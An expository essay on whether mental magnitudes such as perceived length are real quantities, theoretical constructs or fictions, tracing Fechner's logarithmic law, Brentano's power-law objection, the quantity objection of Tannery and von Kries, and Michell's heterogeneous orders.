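# Whether mental magnitudes are real, theoretical constructs or useful fictions

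## What perceived length is supposed to be

A mental magnitude is a supposed inner quantity, such as the loudness a tone has for a listener, the intensity a pain has for the person in pain, or the length a line appears to have. Other people cannot observe it directly. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive, has dealt with such quantities since Gustav Fechner founded it in 1860. Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about what they are and whether they exist. Perceived length is a good example because hardly anyone disputes how to measure physical length.

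In 1889 the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described a figure in which two lines of equal length look unequal. Both have short fins at their ends. On one, the fins fold back along the shaft, as on a double-headed arrow. On the other, they spread out beyond the ends, like the feathers of an arrow, and this line looks longer. Writers use "inward" for opposite versions of the figure, and Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, use it for the longer-looking line. One line still looks longer to someone who has watched both being measured, and Amir and Firestone recount that the philosopher Jerry Fodor based part of his theory of the mind on this fact.

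In one experiment in *The perception of interpersonal distance is distorted by the Müller-Lyer illusion*, people judged the gap between two circles. With no arrows, their estimates were about 98% of its true size. Arrows outside the circles, pointing in at them, raised the figure to 116%, and arrows inside the gap, pointing out, lowered it to 86%. Effects of this size are fairly typical. In a review of work on apparent size and weight, Ross (1997) notes that geometrical illusions do not usually exceed a factor of 1.3.

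### From the line to the report

The physical length of a line, L, is what a ruler measures. The response, R, is what the observer does about it, such as saying "ten centimetres", pressing a key or dragging the end of another line. The perceived length, S, is how long the line looks, and it is supposed to come between the physical length and the response.

The usual picture joins the three in a chain:

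S = f(L)

R = g(S)

The first rule, f, which psychologists call the psychophysical function, takes a physical length L to a perceived length S. The second, g, is the response function, and it takes S to an observable response R. Anyone in the laboratory can observe L and R, by measuring the line and recording the key press, but not S. An experimenter therefore observes only the two rules combined, R = g(f(L)).

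*Public Objects and Private Qualia* (Hoffman, 2013) describes what most psychophysicists assume about the first link, then criticises part of it. They assume that a tone has an amplitude whether or not anyone hears it, but has a loudness only when someone does, and that this loudness can differ between listeners. On this view the link is causal, because the stimulus acts on the sense organ and, through the nervous system, produces an experience. For a line, f then describes how lines cause appearances of length.

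The Müller-Lyer figure requires a small correction to the notation. If its two lines have the same length L but different perceived lengths S, then S cannot depend on L alone. The function f needs a second input for the surroundings, and S = f(L) is shorthand for the case where the fins and anything else nearby stay the same. We can also think of this as one function of L for outspread fins and another for folded fins.

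The way experimenters measure the illusion makes it clearer which links they can observe. When the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers took the figure to the Torres Strait, in work published in 1901, he had people move a slide until the two lines looked equal. The method has barely changed. In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* (Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues, 2026), thirty volunteers used a computer mouse to adjust a shaft on a screen. One shaft spanned 8 degrees of the visual field. The other started at a random length between 2 and 21 degrees, and the volunteer adjusted it, with no time limit, until the two looked equal. In half the trials, the two shafts swapped roles.

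Suppose a volunteer sets the line with folded fins to 110 mm to match a 100 mm line with outspread fins. The public result is a pair of physical lengths, 100 and 110 mm. The interpretation is that the two lines now have the same S, but the result does not give S a number. The extra 10 mm is the physical length the volunteer needed to add, not an amount of perceived length.

The difference between a participant's setting and perceived length is easy to miss, because the field often uses the same words for both. Le, Chouinard and colleagues (2026), in *Acute technostress, schizotypal traits, and visual illusion perception in the general population*, had 35 people adjust one line with key presses until it appeared the same size as the other. They told participants not to aim for a perfect match, since "we want to know how your eyes have been tricked". They scored the illusion's strength as (A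 − B)/(A + B), where A and B are each the "perceived size" in one of the two arrangements. Someone who sets the folded-fin line to 110 mm and the outspread one to 91 mm, each against a 100 mm standard, would score 19/201, or about 0.09. A score of zero would mean no illusion, and the group's average was about two and a half standard deviations above that. But the values used for "perceived size" are settings in pixels. Whether they also measure something inside the participant depends on what one takes S to be.

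### Order, differences and ratios

Calling S a quantity is a stronger claim than saying that lines look longer or shorter. How much stronger depends on what the numbers assigned to S would have to represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains this using the scale types that the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens proposed in 1946, three of which matter for length.

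An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. Celsius is an interval scale. Equal steps on it represent equal differences in temperature, but its zero is arbitrary, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86. Length in metres is a ratio scale. Its zero means no length, and a line twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

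The corresponding claims about perceived length are that line A looks longer than line B, that A looks longer than B by as much as B looks longer than C, and that A looks twice as long as B. Most people would readily accept the first, which is all the basic Müller-Lyer effect requires. *Type 1 and Type 2 Expts* illustrates the third kind of claim with a buyer who wants loudspeakers "twice as loud", and says that doubling perceived loudness typically takes five to ten times the acoustic energy. That finding presupposes that perceived loudness has ratios. Physical length has a unit that people can see and handle, whereas Rakover (2020) argues that psychological concepts have units only in theory, with no observable counterpart.

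One long-standing candidate for a unit of perceived length is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person detects at a fixed rate. For example, a person might compare a 100 mm line with a slightly longer one many times, saying each time which is longer. If they reach 75% correct once the gap is 3 mm, their just noticeable difference at 100 mm is 3 mm by the 75% standard.

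For many kinds of stimulus, the just noticeable difference grows roughly in proportion to the stimulus, a regularity known as Weber's law. For length, this is written ΔL/L = k, where ΔL is the just noticeable difference, L is the length and k is a constant called the Weber fraction. *Testing the validity of online psychophysical measurement of body image perception* uses a fraction of 5% as an example; for lines, that would mean a threshold of 5 mm at 100 mm and 10 mm at 200 mm. The law holds only approximately for length, and only in some arrangements. According to Ross, it works when the lines appear one after the other or some distance apart, though the fraction rises for short lines. When the lines are close together with one pair of ends aligned, the task becomes spotting a small overhang, and the threshold no longer depends on how long the lines are.

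A just noticeable difference is measured in millimetres, and an experimenter can find it from L and R without mentioning S. Using it as a unit of perceived length requires assuming that every just noticeable step adds the same amount to S. How long a line looks is also different from how finely someone can distinguish it from lines of similar length. *The BTPI*, a paper on an online set of illusion tests, cites an earlier experiment in which the Müller-Lyer figure did not change the just noticeable difference on average.

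People can also agree on the threshold data and disagree about which link in the chain explains them. *Weber’s Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* reports that Fechner attributed Weber's law to perception, while Wilhelm Wundt, another founder of experimental psychology, attributed it to how people judge one sensation against another. In the notation above, they disagreed, roughly, about whether the regularity belongs to f or to g.

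### Two questions and four answers

Discussions of mental magnitudes often conflate two questions that have separate answers. The first is whether S names something inner that can be measured, besides the lines and the responses. The second is whether that inner thing has amounts, meaning that there are definite differences or ratios between its degrees.

A person can accept that lines really do look some way to us, and that some look longer than others, but deny that there is any fact about how many times longer they look. Henri Bergson drew this distinction in *Time and Free Will* when he observed that even opponents of psychophysics were content to call one sensation more intense than another. The psychophysicists went further and claimed that it could be two or three times as intense. More recently, Larroulet Philippi has used the name "quantity objection" for the argument that the attributes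 studied by the human sciences are merely ordinal, so no future improvement in method could measure them quantitatively.

Conversely, someone who denies that there is anything inner can still work with genuine quantities, because the settings people make in a matching task are lengths, and lengths have ratios.

In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) adapts a definition from the mathematician Otto Hölder to state exactly what it takes for an attribute to have amounts. Among other conditions, the larger of any two different magnitudes must consist of the smaller plus some third magnitude, and the order of addition must make no difference. The second condition can be checked directly with rods. If one rod exactly spans two others laid end to end, it must still span them after they swap places. Temperatures and densities cannot be joined in this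 way, and the evidence that they are quantities is entirely indirect, so being unable to join two perceived lengths does not by itself show that they have no amounts. Michell's main point is that the claim that an attribute has amounts is an empirical hypothesis. It could be false of any attribute, physical or psychological, and anyone who relies on it is responsible for testing it.

There are four main answers to what S is. On the dualist reading, S is a real quantity in a private realm, which only the person looking at the line knows directly. On the behaviourist reading, talk of S is just talk about observable behaviour. To say that two lines have the same perceived length for someone is to say only that the person matches them, ranks them together and so on. B. F. Skinner took this approach to the word "length" itself. In *Cumulative Record*, he suggests that one could answer "What is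 length?" by listing the circumstances in which people emit the response "length".

Someone who treats S as a theoretical construct posits it to explain what people do, and accepts that it may turn out not to exist. Atoms and caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, were both posited this way, and only atoms survived. *How Heavy Is an Illusory Length?* reports a result that such a construct might have to explain. The experimenters fixed arrowheads to solid bars of identical size and weight, and the bars that looked longer also felt lighter. A single S could explain both effects, but their sizes are hard to reconcile with earlier findings. A 4% increase in illusory length went with a 7% drop in felt weight, whereas an earlier study had needed a 20% increase in physical size to get a 5.5% drop. One explanation the paper considers is that people use one estimate of size to judge length and another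 to judge weight, in which case a single S would have to be replaced by two constructs.

The remaining answer is that S is a useful fiction. A theorist may use S to make the equations easier to handle without believing that S exists, just as an economist writes about the average household.

"Dualist" and "behaviourist" here describe interpretations of a quantity, and they are a poor guide to what particular authors believe. The dualist interpretation does not require a soul or a separate mental substance. Few authors hold either interpretation in pure form, and ordinary laboratory practice mixes them. For example, Le and colleagues asked people how the lines appeared to them, which sounds like a question about something private, and then entered pixel counts under the heading of perceived size.

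Someone can believe that S is a real quantity without being a dualist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes realists about measurement as people who take it to estimate mind-independent properties. For a mental property like S, "mind-independent" means that its value would not depend on what the person measuring it thinks. Michell is a realist of this kind, and his realism requires only a natural world that people can come to know by observation. On such a view, perceived length could be a quantitative feature of a brain state that others cannot yet observe for purely practical reasons.

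## Sensation as a private quantity

Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860) is the fullest attempt to measure a mental magnitude as something real but private, and one of the oldest. Fechner set out to calculate the amount of a sensation from the amount of the stimulus that goes with it. As the philosopher Franz Brentano pointed out in *Psychologie vom empirischen Standpunkte* (1874), people had long timed mental events by regular physical motions, such as those of a clock, and Fechner wanted a physical measure for the strength of sensations too. For perceived length, that means finding the rule f in S = f(L), where S is the sensation and L is the physical length, without ever observing S.

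### Counting noticeable steps

Fechner's rule is easiest to derive from just noticeable differences. Suppose a person can tell two separate lines apart once one is 2% longer than the other. Starting from 100 mm, the next line that looks longer is 102 mm, the one after that is 104.04 mm, and so on, with each step slightly bigger in millimetres than the last. After 35 steps the line is 100 × 1.02³⁵ mm long, which is almost exactly 200 mm. The first step up from 200 mm is 4 mm rather than 2 mm, and another 35 steps lead to 400 mm.

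So far this is Weber's law, which concerns only lines and responses. If we also assume that every just noticeable step adds the same amount to perceived length, S, then the first and second doublings each add 35 units to S, although the first covers 100 mm and the second 200 mm.

The general formula takes a few lines of algebra. Let w be the Weber fraction (0.02 here), L₀ the shortest line the person can see at all, and c the amount that each step adds to S. After n steps up from L₀, the line has the length

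L = L₀(1 + w)ⁿ

so the number of steps is n = ln(L/L₀) / ln(1 + w). If S is zero at L₀ and each step adds c, then

S = nc = k ln(L/L₀), where k = c / ln(1 + w).

Fechner explained his law to readers who didn't know calculus by pointing to a table of logarithms. Going from 10 to 11 adds 0.0414 to the logarithm, and so does going from 100 to 110 or from 1,000 to 1,100. He thought that a sensation likewise increases by the same amount whenever its stimulus grows by the same proportion.

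The 2% is only an illustration, but it is probably not far off. Fechner's *My own viewpoint on mental measurement (1887)* describes two rulers, one 1% longer than the other, and notes that people generally cannot see the difference when the rulers lie end to end. The threshold for that arrangement would then be above 1%, though Fechner was making a passing remark, not reporting a threshold experiment. *The Fechner-Brentano Controversy on the Measurement of Sensation* (Seron, 2011) gives a figure of about 1/40, or 2.5%, for weights. With a 1% threshold, a doubling would take about 70 steps instead of 35, but every doubling would still take the same number.

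The zero point matters more. If L₀ were 1 mm, a 100 mm line would have an S of about 233 steps, and a line with twice that S would be 10 metres long. If L₀ were 0.1 mm, the second line would be 100 metres long. Hardly anyone would say that a ten-metre line looks only twice as long as a ten-centimetre one, and Ross notes that scaling experiments tend to give a straight-line relation for length. Someone who accepts Fechner's law can reply that what people say does not reflect ratios of S, but that shifts the problem from f to the response function g.

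The formula gives negative values below L₀. In 1860 Fechner took these to represent unconscious sensations. According to Seron, he later denied having meant this strictly and compared the negative values to imaginary numbers.

Fechner did not think his programme depended on Weber's law. He compared the law to Kepler's laws in astronomy, which are worth having even though real planets deviate from them. Where Weber's law fails, as it does for very short lines, one could find the noticeable steps by experiment and add those up instead, which would give a different formula by the same method.

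### Equal steps and equally noticeable steps

Weber's law is an empirical finding, at least where it holds, but the claim that each noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation is not. Brentano objected that people had accepted this claim as obvious. He argued that it is obvious only that the steps are equally *noticeable*.

His example was length. Adding a line to an inch makes a more noticeable difference than adding a line to a foot. Unless the lengths lie on top of each other, we compare what we see now with what we remember, and we confuse two things in memory more easily the more alike they are. A foot plus a line is more like a foot than an inch plus a line is like an inch. To change the foot as noticeably as the line changes the inch, we would have to add a whole inch.

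Brentano concluded that two increases in sensation are equally noticeable when they are the same proportion of the sensation already present. Together with Weber's law, this implies that equal ratios of stimulus produce equal ratios of sensation, whereas Fechner held that they produce equal differences. Then dS/S = p · dL/L, so S = aLᵖ, a power law with constants a and p. Brentano did not specify p. Perceived length might double whenever the line doubles, as common sense suggests, but his law also allows sensation to grow by a third whenever the stimulus grows by half. The table shows both cases for the same person with the same 2% threshold.

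| Line | Noticeable steps from 100 mm | S added since 100 mm, if all steps are equal | S if it doubles with the line (100 mm line = 100) | S if it grows by a third when the line grows by half (100 mm line = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 mm | 35 | 35 | 200 | 164 |
| 400 mm | 70 | 70 | 400 | 267 |

No threshold experiment can choose between the last three columns, because all of them go with the same 35 steps per doubling.

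The psychologist G. F. Stout, in *A Manual Of Psychology*, tried to settle the matter using only lines. A 3-inch line is one inch longer than a 2-inch line, and a 7-inch line is one inch longer than a 6-inch line. He argued that the extra inches also look equal, since each affects the eye in much the same way under similar viewing conditions. Yet the first pair of lines looks less alike than the second. How unlike two lines look therefore depends on their ratio, and two pairs can look equally unlike without differing equally in perceived length.

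I think this works against Fechner only if perceived lengths add up as inches do.

Under Fechner's logarithmic law, going from 2 to 3 inches adds more than twice as much to S as going from 6 to 7, so the first pair should look less alike, and it does. Stout's premise that the inches look equal is plausible, but it directly contradicts the law.

Fechner never accepted the correction. Seron reports that in an 1874 letter Fechner called the distinction between equal and equally noticeable increases incomprehensible. Brentano also thought that attention could change how intense a sensation is. Fechner answered that a sheet of paper does not look brighter when we attend to it more closely. Brentano replied that this answer relies on the distinction Fechner had rejected, because it separates how strong a sensation is from how noticeable it is.

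In 1887, Fechner offered a better defence, arguing that people can judge directly whether two differences are equal. Astronomers had sorted stars by eye into brightness classes that looked equally spaced. Much later, instruments showed that the ratio of physical brightness between neighbouring classes was roughly constant, as the logarithmic law predicts. Fechner also cited bisection experiments, in which people adjust a surface until its brightness looks halfway between that of two others.

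The same test would separate the two laws for length. If asked for a line halfway between 100 mm and 400 mm, a person whose answers follow Fechner's law should choose 200 mm, and a person whose perceived length doubles when the line's length doubles should choose 250 mm. But early bisection experiments on brightness did not settle the dispute. Ross recounts that Joseph Plateau used one such experiment to argue for a power law, while Joseph Delboeuf, using better apparatus, found that the midpoints shifted with the lighting and fitted a modified logarithmic law. Bisection also assumes that people who say "halfway" are comparing differences in S, not ratios.

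### The complaint about the mathematics

Other critics thought the derivation failed even if all noticeable steps were equal. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, trace this complaint from the physicist Adolf Elsas in 1886 to R. Duncan Luce and Ward Edwards in 1958.

The derivation the critics had in mind starts from a single noticeable step, for which ΔS = (c/w)(ΔL/L). This is trivially true, since ΔL/L equals w. The derivation then treats the small finite changes as infinitely small and integrates to get S = (c/w) ln(L/L₀). But for a single 2% step, this formula gives (c/0.02) × ln 1.02, or about 0.99c, although the derivation assumed that the step adds exactly c. The error is tiny at 2%, but for weights judged by pressure, where Stout uses a Weber fraction of one third, the formula gives only 0.86c.

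Counting whole steps, as above, avoids the contradiction because it gives k = c/ln(1 + w) instead of c/w. Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that Fechner never made the mistake. On their reading, he derived his law in two valid ways, neither of which used just noticeable differences.

Both ways start from the principle that how different two stimuli seem depends only on their ratio. Let F(r) be the perceived difference between two lines when one is r times as long as the other. The difference between 100 mm and 400 mm has to equal the difference between 100 mm and 200 mm plus the difference between 200 mm and 400 mm, so F(4) = F(2) + F(2). More generally,

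F(xy) = F(x) + F(y)

for any two ratios x and y that are at least 1. The mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy had studied equations of this type, and Fechner knew his work. Apart from badly behaved functions, which the requirement that F never be negative rules out, the only solutions are F(r) = K log r. The better-known derivation reaches the same result by differentiating.

Dzhafarov and Colonius blame much of the confusion on Fechner's use of the name "Weber's law" for both the finding about thresholds and his own principle about ratios. They also point out that the size of a just noticeable difference depends on the experimenter's standard. A standard only slightly above chance gives a very small Weber fraction, and the gap between c/w and c/ln(1 + w) shrinks as the fraction does.

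This is a convincing defence of the mathematics, but it does not answer Brentano. The threshold finding is about responses, while the principle about ratios is about sensations, and Brentano's law contradicts that principle. If perceived length doubles with the line, the perceived difference between 200 mm and 400 mm is twice that between 100 mm and 200 mm, even though both pairs have the same ratio. Dzhafarov and Colonius themselves ask why anyone should adopt the principle if it has no link to thresholds. In their view, the lasting part of Fechner's work is the more general idea of adding up a person's sensitivity at each point along a range of stimuli. Experimenters can measure that sensitivity from responses. Treating the total as an amount of sensation is a further step, and it requires the same kind of choice as before.

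### Measuring without an independent check

Checking that choice seems to require already having a measure of sensation. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, describes this as a general problem of measurement. We read temperature from the height of a mercury column because we know how mercury expands as it warms, but finding out how it expands seems to require measuring temperature first. Likewise, Fechner needed to know how S depends on L to measure S, but he needed to measure S to find that out.

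Luchetti argues that Fechner kept the circularity under control by assuming that all human beings share the same physiology, an assumption that has received much less attention than the equality of steps. In his weight-comparison experiments, Fechner was the only subject. He repeated the comparisons many times and treated the variation statistically, which dealt with lapses of judgement but could not show whether other people's senses worked like his. The assumption of a shared physiology served the same purpose as standardising thermometers does in physics.

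This explains how Fechner could generalise from himself to other people, but it does not support the assumption that the steps are equal. If everyone has the same senses, everyone has the same f, but f could still be logarithmic or a power law.

Luchetti also makes the more ambitious claim that the circle need not be vicious. Scientists can adopt a provisional standard, use it to collect data, and then use the data to correct the standard. Thermometry progressed this way. Luchetti counts Fechner's scale as a successful first round of this process for sensation, even though S. S. Stevens later used judgements such as "half as heavy" to argue that just noticeable differences are not equal.

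The comparison with temperature is encouraging up to a point. Stevens' correction assumes that people report ratios of sensation when they judge halves and doubles, and that assumption needs checking as much as Fechner's did. Repeated correction can make the methods agree better with each other, but it is harder to say whether it also brings them closer to a private quantity, because more than one combination of f and g could produce the same thoroughly consistent set of judgements. Fechner hoped that a law linking sensation to brain processes would eventually provide the missing support, and Luchetti acknowledges that nobody has yet supplied it.

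### One reality and two points of view

Fechner thought that mind and body are one reality seen from two perspectives, so he was not a dualist in the usual sense. He explained his view by adapting an old philosophical image of mind and body as two clocks that always agree. Earlier accounts supposed that someone keeps adjusting both clocks, or that their maker built them to run in step. Fechner thought these accounts had missed the simplest possibility, which The Psychologist quotes from the *Elements*: "they are not really two different clocks".

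Luchetti explains that for Fechner, light from a line causes a process in the nervous system, and the sensation accompanies that process. Strictly speaking, then, the stimulus does not cause the sensation, and the formula linking L to S describes a dependable correlation that leaves out the bodily process in between. In 1851 Fechner had called the mental intensity of an element "a mathematical fiction" that served only for calculation, which sounds closer to treating S as a useful fiction than as a private fact.

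It is still reasonable to read Fechner's programme as dualist about *quantities*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) quotes his aim of relating "the physical and the psychological worlds", and his method assigns separate amounts to each. The clearest evidence is in his 1887 paper. He says there that when two people each have a sensation, the sensations really differ, but neither person can perceive the difference, however large, because nobody has both sensations to compare. He suggests treating this as an infinitely large difference threshold. So if you and I look at the same line, there is a fact about whether it looks longer to you, though neither of us could find out by comparing.

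The dualist reading is attractive because it treats psychophysics as the study of how things look, sound and feel, whereas a purely behavioural account would make it the study of settings and key presses. It also makes claims about intensity true or false in the ordinary way. Two patients may both rate their pain as 6 out of 10 while one is in much more pain, and on this reading that difference is a fact about the patients that doesn't depend on their ratings.

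It also gives a natural explanation of illusions. Suppose outspread fins affect S exactly as a 10% increase in physical length would. Then the 100 mm line with outspread fins and the 110 mm line with folded fins match because they have the same S. Under Fechner's law, a 10% increase adds just under five of the 2% steps to S at any length. The illusion should therefore be a constant percentage of the line's length, and the Weber fraction should stay at 2%.

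Fechner's "Parallel Law", as Ross describes it, predicts that changing only how strong stimuli seem should leave people just as good at telling them apart. Contrary to this law, when adaptation or an illusion changes how heavy objects feel, people usually get worse at discriminating between weights. There is less evidence about length. A 1967 experiment varied viewing distance to separate the size of a line's image in the eye from its apparent size, and found that the Weber fraction followed neither exactly but fell in between. These results count against Fechner's version of the private quantity, though someone could reject the Parallel Law and still hold that sensation is a private quantity.

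Only the subject has access to S, so an experimenter cannot check by looking that the steps are equal. Fechner's own theory makes it difficult for the subject to check either, because he came to distinguish the difference between two sensations from the *felt* difference between them. According to a formula in the 1887 paper, the felt difference is always smaller by one threshold step. With a 2% threshold, lines of 100 mm and 200 mm differ by 35 steps in S but feel only 34 steps apart, and lines of 100 mm and 102 mm differ by a full step but feel no different.

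Stout gives a reason to accept such unnoticed differences. A person may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and yet be able to tell A from C. If A and B produced the same sensation, and B and C did too, then A and C would also produce the same sensation. There must therefore be differences in sensation that the person having them cannot detect. The subject then has better access to S than the experimenter does, but the subject's judgement about S can still be wrong.

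## Whether sensations come in amounts at all

Fechner and Brentano disagreed about how perceived length grows with physical length, but both assumed that it grows by definite amounts. Other critics rejected that assumption. They accepted that sensations are real, and most accepted that some are stronger than others, but they denied that a sensation is ever stronger by a particular amount. The psychologist Edwin Boring named this the quantity objection in 1921. If it is right, better access to S would not help, because even someone who could observe their own sensations perfectly would find no amounts in them.

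### One pain ten times as strong as another

The French mathematician Jules Tannery attacked Fechner in the *Revue Scientifique* in 1875. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) explains Tannery's reasoning with metres. A metre added to ten metres is the same length as a metre added to a hundred, and it is always the same kind of thing as the length already there. Tannery thought sensations of heat don't add up this way. If an object in your hand keeps getting hotter, the feeling eventually turns into pain, which is a different kind of feeling and involves different nerves. He held that the feelings in between also differ in kind, though less, so they come in a definite order without any one thing increasing along the series.

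The German physiologist Johannes von Kries, in *Ueber die Messung intensiver Grössen und über das sogenannte psychophysische Gesetz* (1882), asked what it could mean for two steps in intensity to be equal. Any measurement has to equate some differences with others. With lengths we know what that means, since the same rod can fit both gaps. Von Kries argued that nothing gives a similar meaning to the claim that the step from a faint sensation to a stronger one equals a step higher up the scale. His clearest case was pain. He wrote that what it means for one pain to be exactly ten times as strong as another is "simply unfathomable". He compared trying to equate steps in sensation to trying to work out what length is equal to a second.

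Von Kries distinguished meaningless claims from false ones. The claim that all the liquid water on Earth amounts to 100 kilograms is false, and it can be false only because it has a definite meaning. To say that one conversation is ten times as boring as another has no such meaning, so it is neither true nor false. He also thought a contemporary, Zeller, had missed the point by complaining that psychology has no fixed standards of measurement. Psychologists could produce nearly constant sensations to serve as standards. A standard pinprick, for example, would give everyone something to compare their pains with, but it would not give "ten pinpricks' worth of pain" a meaning.

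Von Kries did allow measurement by convention. We may decide to treat all just noticeable steps as equal and then count them, but a different decision would be just as legitimate. He thought that Fechner's law and Brentano's rest on different conventions about which steps are equal, and that the dispute between them is only about words.

Seron reports that the philosopher Alexius Meinong saw a difficulty in von Kries's argument. The argument relied on intensities having no parts, but physical intensities have no parts either, and von Kries took those to be measurable. Von Kries answered that physics measures an intensity by reducing it to counts, lengths and times. Population density, for example, is a number of people divided by an area. He thought that only an arbitrary convention could link sensations to such quantities.

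William James, writing in 1890, agreed with part of this. He said that when we introspect, the feeling of pink is not a portion of the feeling of scarlet, and the light of an electric arc does not seem to contain a candle's light. But he thought that "twice as bright" still means something. If we imagine all the degrees of brightness in a row, starting from the faintest, the gap between the brighter light and the dimmer one seems about as wide as the gap between the dimmer one and the start of the row. James therefore accepted comparisons between gaps, which von Kries found meaningless. He also mentioned Joseph Jastrow's experiments on the lengths of sticks, in which the intervals people estimated were directly proportional to the real ones. If James is right, perceived length can have differences of definite size, even though a sensation is not a sum of units.

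### Four versions of the objection

In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* (2024), Larroulet Philippi first separates the quantity objection, which is about the attribute itself, from two complaints that people often confuse with it. One is that happiness ratings might rise only with the logarithm of happiness. This criticises the ratings but assumes that happiness has amounts, since only amounts have logarithms. The other is that we cannot join sensations end to end, as we can rods, which is a complaint about our methods. He distinguishes four versions of the quantity objection, which he calls extensiveness, conceivability, homogeneity and causal bases.

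According to the extensiveness version, an attribute is a quantity only if an object gets its amount from the amounts of its parts. Boring gave this kind of argument in his own summary when he wrote that introspection does not show that a strong sensation contains weaker ones. Mass meets the condition, but temperature does not. If you pour away half of a litre of water at 60 degrees, the other half is still at 60 degrees. Its density does not change either. Temperature and density are undoubtedly quantities, so the premise is false.

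The mistake comes from confusing objects with degrees. The temperatures of the two halves do not add up to 60, but a rise of ten degrees does consist of ten rises of one degree. Von Kries seems to have made this mistake when he contrasted a loud tone, which contains no fainter tones, with a foot, which contains twelve inches. He was comparing a tone, which is a thing that has a loudness, with a foot, which is itself a length. Perceived length is closer to being extensive than loudness is, because each half of a line also appears to have a length. It takes an experiment to find out whether the perceived lengths of the halves add up to that of the whole.

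The conceivability version says that an attribute has no amounts if we cannot conceive of its degrees as adding up. Temperature passes this test today but would have failed it in the Middle Ages, when followers of Aristotle pointed out that two warm bodies brought together do not make a greater heat, and regarded each degree of heat as a separate quality. So what people can conceive depends partly on what they know. Fechner easily conceived of sensations as quantities, and Larroulet Philippi concludes that critics need to explain why nobody should. But von Kries mostly expected that anyone who reflected impartially would agree with him. Nothing in physics refutes this version, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share the intuition.

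Tannery's main point was homogeneity, the requirement that every increase in a quantity be of the same kind as every other. Temperature meets this requirement, even though heating turns ice into water and then into steam, which differ in quality. As Michell points out, these are differences between states of a substance, and other substances melt and boil at quite different temperatures. The requirement still stands, since it is hard to see how we could compare increases of different kinds. But we lack a way to tell whether two increases are of the same kind. Tannery himself treated difference in kind as a matter of degree for the feelings between warmth and pain, and he did not say how much difference would be too much.

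His remark about nerves belongs to the causal bases version, which holds that an attribute cannot be homogeneous if its degrees have different underlying causes. Density is a counterexample. One material may be dense because its atoms are heavy and another because its atoms are close together, yet a gram per cubic centimetre is the same in both. Larroulet Philippi makes the same point about fragility, which can come from an irregular atomic structure or from weak bonds between molecules. So the separate nerves for warmth and pain do not show that the sensations differ in kind, and the case that they do has to rest on how they feel.

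### Differences that differ in kind

The psychologist Joel Michell has revived the homogeneity version and applied it to abilities, attitudes and traits as well as sensations. He accepts that these have an order but denies that they come in amounts, so he first has to explain how something can have one without the other. Bergson held that order always implies quantity, and concluded that sensations only seem to have an order.

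Michell claims that for some ordered attributes, there is no number for how much greater one instance is than another. This is different from not knowing the number. In an example Larroulet Philippi discusses, we may know which of two presidential inaugurations drew the larger crowd without knowing how much larger it was, but there is still a number to find out.

Depression may be something that can be ranked but doesn't come in amounts. Suppose that Ann is more depressed than Ben because she is more prone to suicidal thoughts, and Ben is more depressed than Carl because he is more vulnerable to anxiety. A clinician can rank all three, but there is no answer to whether the gap between Ann and Ben is larger than the gap between Ben and Carl, because one is a gap in suicidal thinking and the other a gap in anxiety. Gaps in length can be compared because they differ only in size. The gap between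 2 and 4 cm, for example, is twice the gap between 1 and 2 cm.

Michell calls an attribute with this structure a heterogeneous order, and takes his proof that such orders exist from Immanuel Kant. The concepts human, primate, mammal, vertebrate and animal form an ordered series, because being human includes being a primate, being a primate includes being a mammal, and so on. But the difference between humans and other primates neither includes nor is included in the difference between primates and other mammals.

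Michell finds the same idea in a remark by Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale. Binet wrote that his scale did not measure intelligence and instead gave "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American use, underlined the phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" next to it.

If the degrees of mathematical ability differ in kind, teaching that helps a beginner may not help an advanced student, and a single score would not show why.

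A heterogeneous order is also difficult to detect from test results. In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) respond to Michell's earlier charge that psychometrics, the field of mental testing, assumes without checking that its attributes are quantities. They argue that the charge is largely irrelevant to item response models, which predict a person's chance of getting a question right from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Michell replies that a heterogeneous order could also produce answers that fit these models.

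One of his examples is a scale of how independently elderly people can live. It lists twelve abilities, from climbing stairs, which people typically lose early, to bowel control. Researchers have reported that data from this scale fit the Rasch model, a widely used item response model. Yet losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe alone are different losses, and there is no obvious sense in which one is twice as large as the other. This is a good reason not to treat a model's fit to the data as proof that the scale measures a quantity.

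Michell's argument is harder to apply to perceived length, which does not involve a range of dissimilar symptoms or skills. People can take in a short line at a glance and may have to move their eyes along a long one, but this is a difference in causes, and the example of density shows that an attribute can come in amounts despite such differences. The argument suits pain better, since a dull ache and agony plausibly differ in more than strength. Michell leaves open whether Tannery was right about sensations.

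### What the reply has to deliver

Michell contrasts a mere set of abilities with a uniform "stuff" that people have more or less of. Larroulet Philippi objects that gravitational force has amounts but is not a stuff, and adds that Michell's account may fail to provide even an order. Suppose that being more depressed means having all of another person's symptoms and at least one more. If Dan is anxious but not suicidal, and Eve is suicidal but not anxious, then neither is more depressed than the other, but they are not equally depressed either.

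The third criticism matters most. Michell equates the attribute with a collection of abilities or symptoms, but a psychologist can instead treat depression as an unobserved condition that causes the symptoms. The symptoms might then differ in kind even though the condition comes in amounts.

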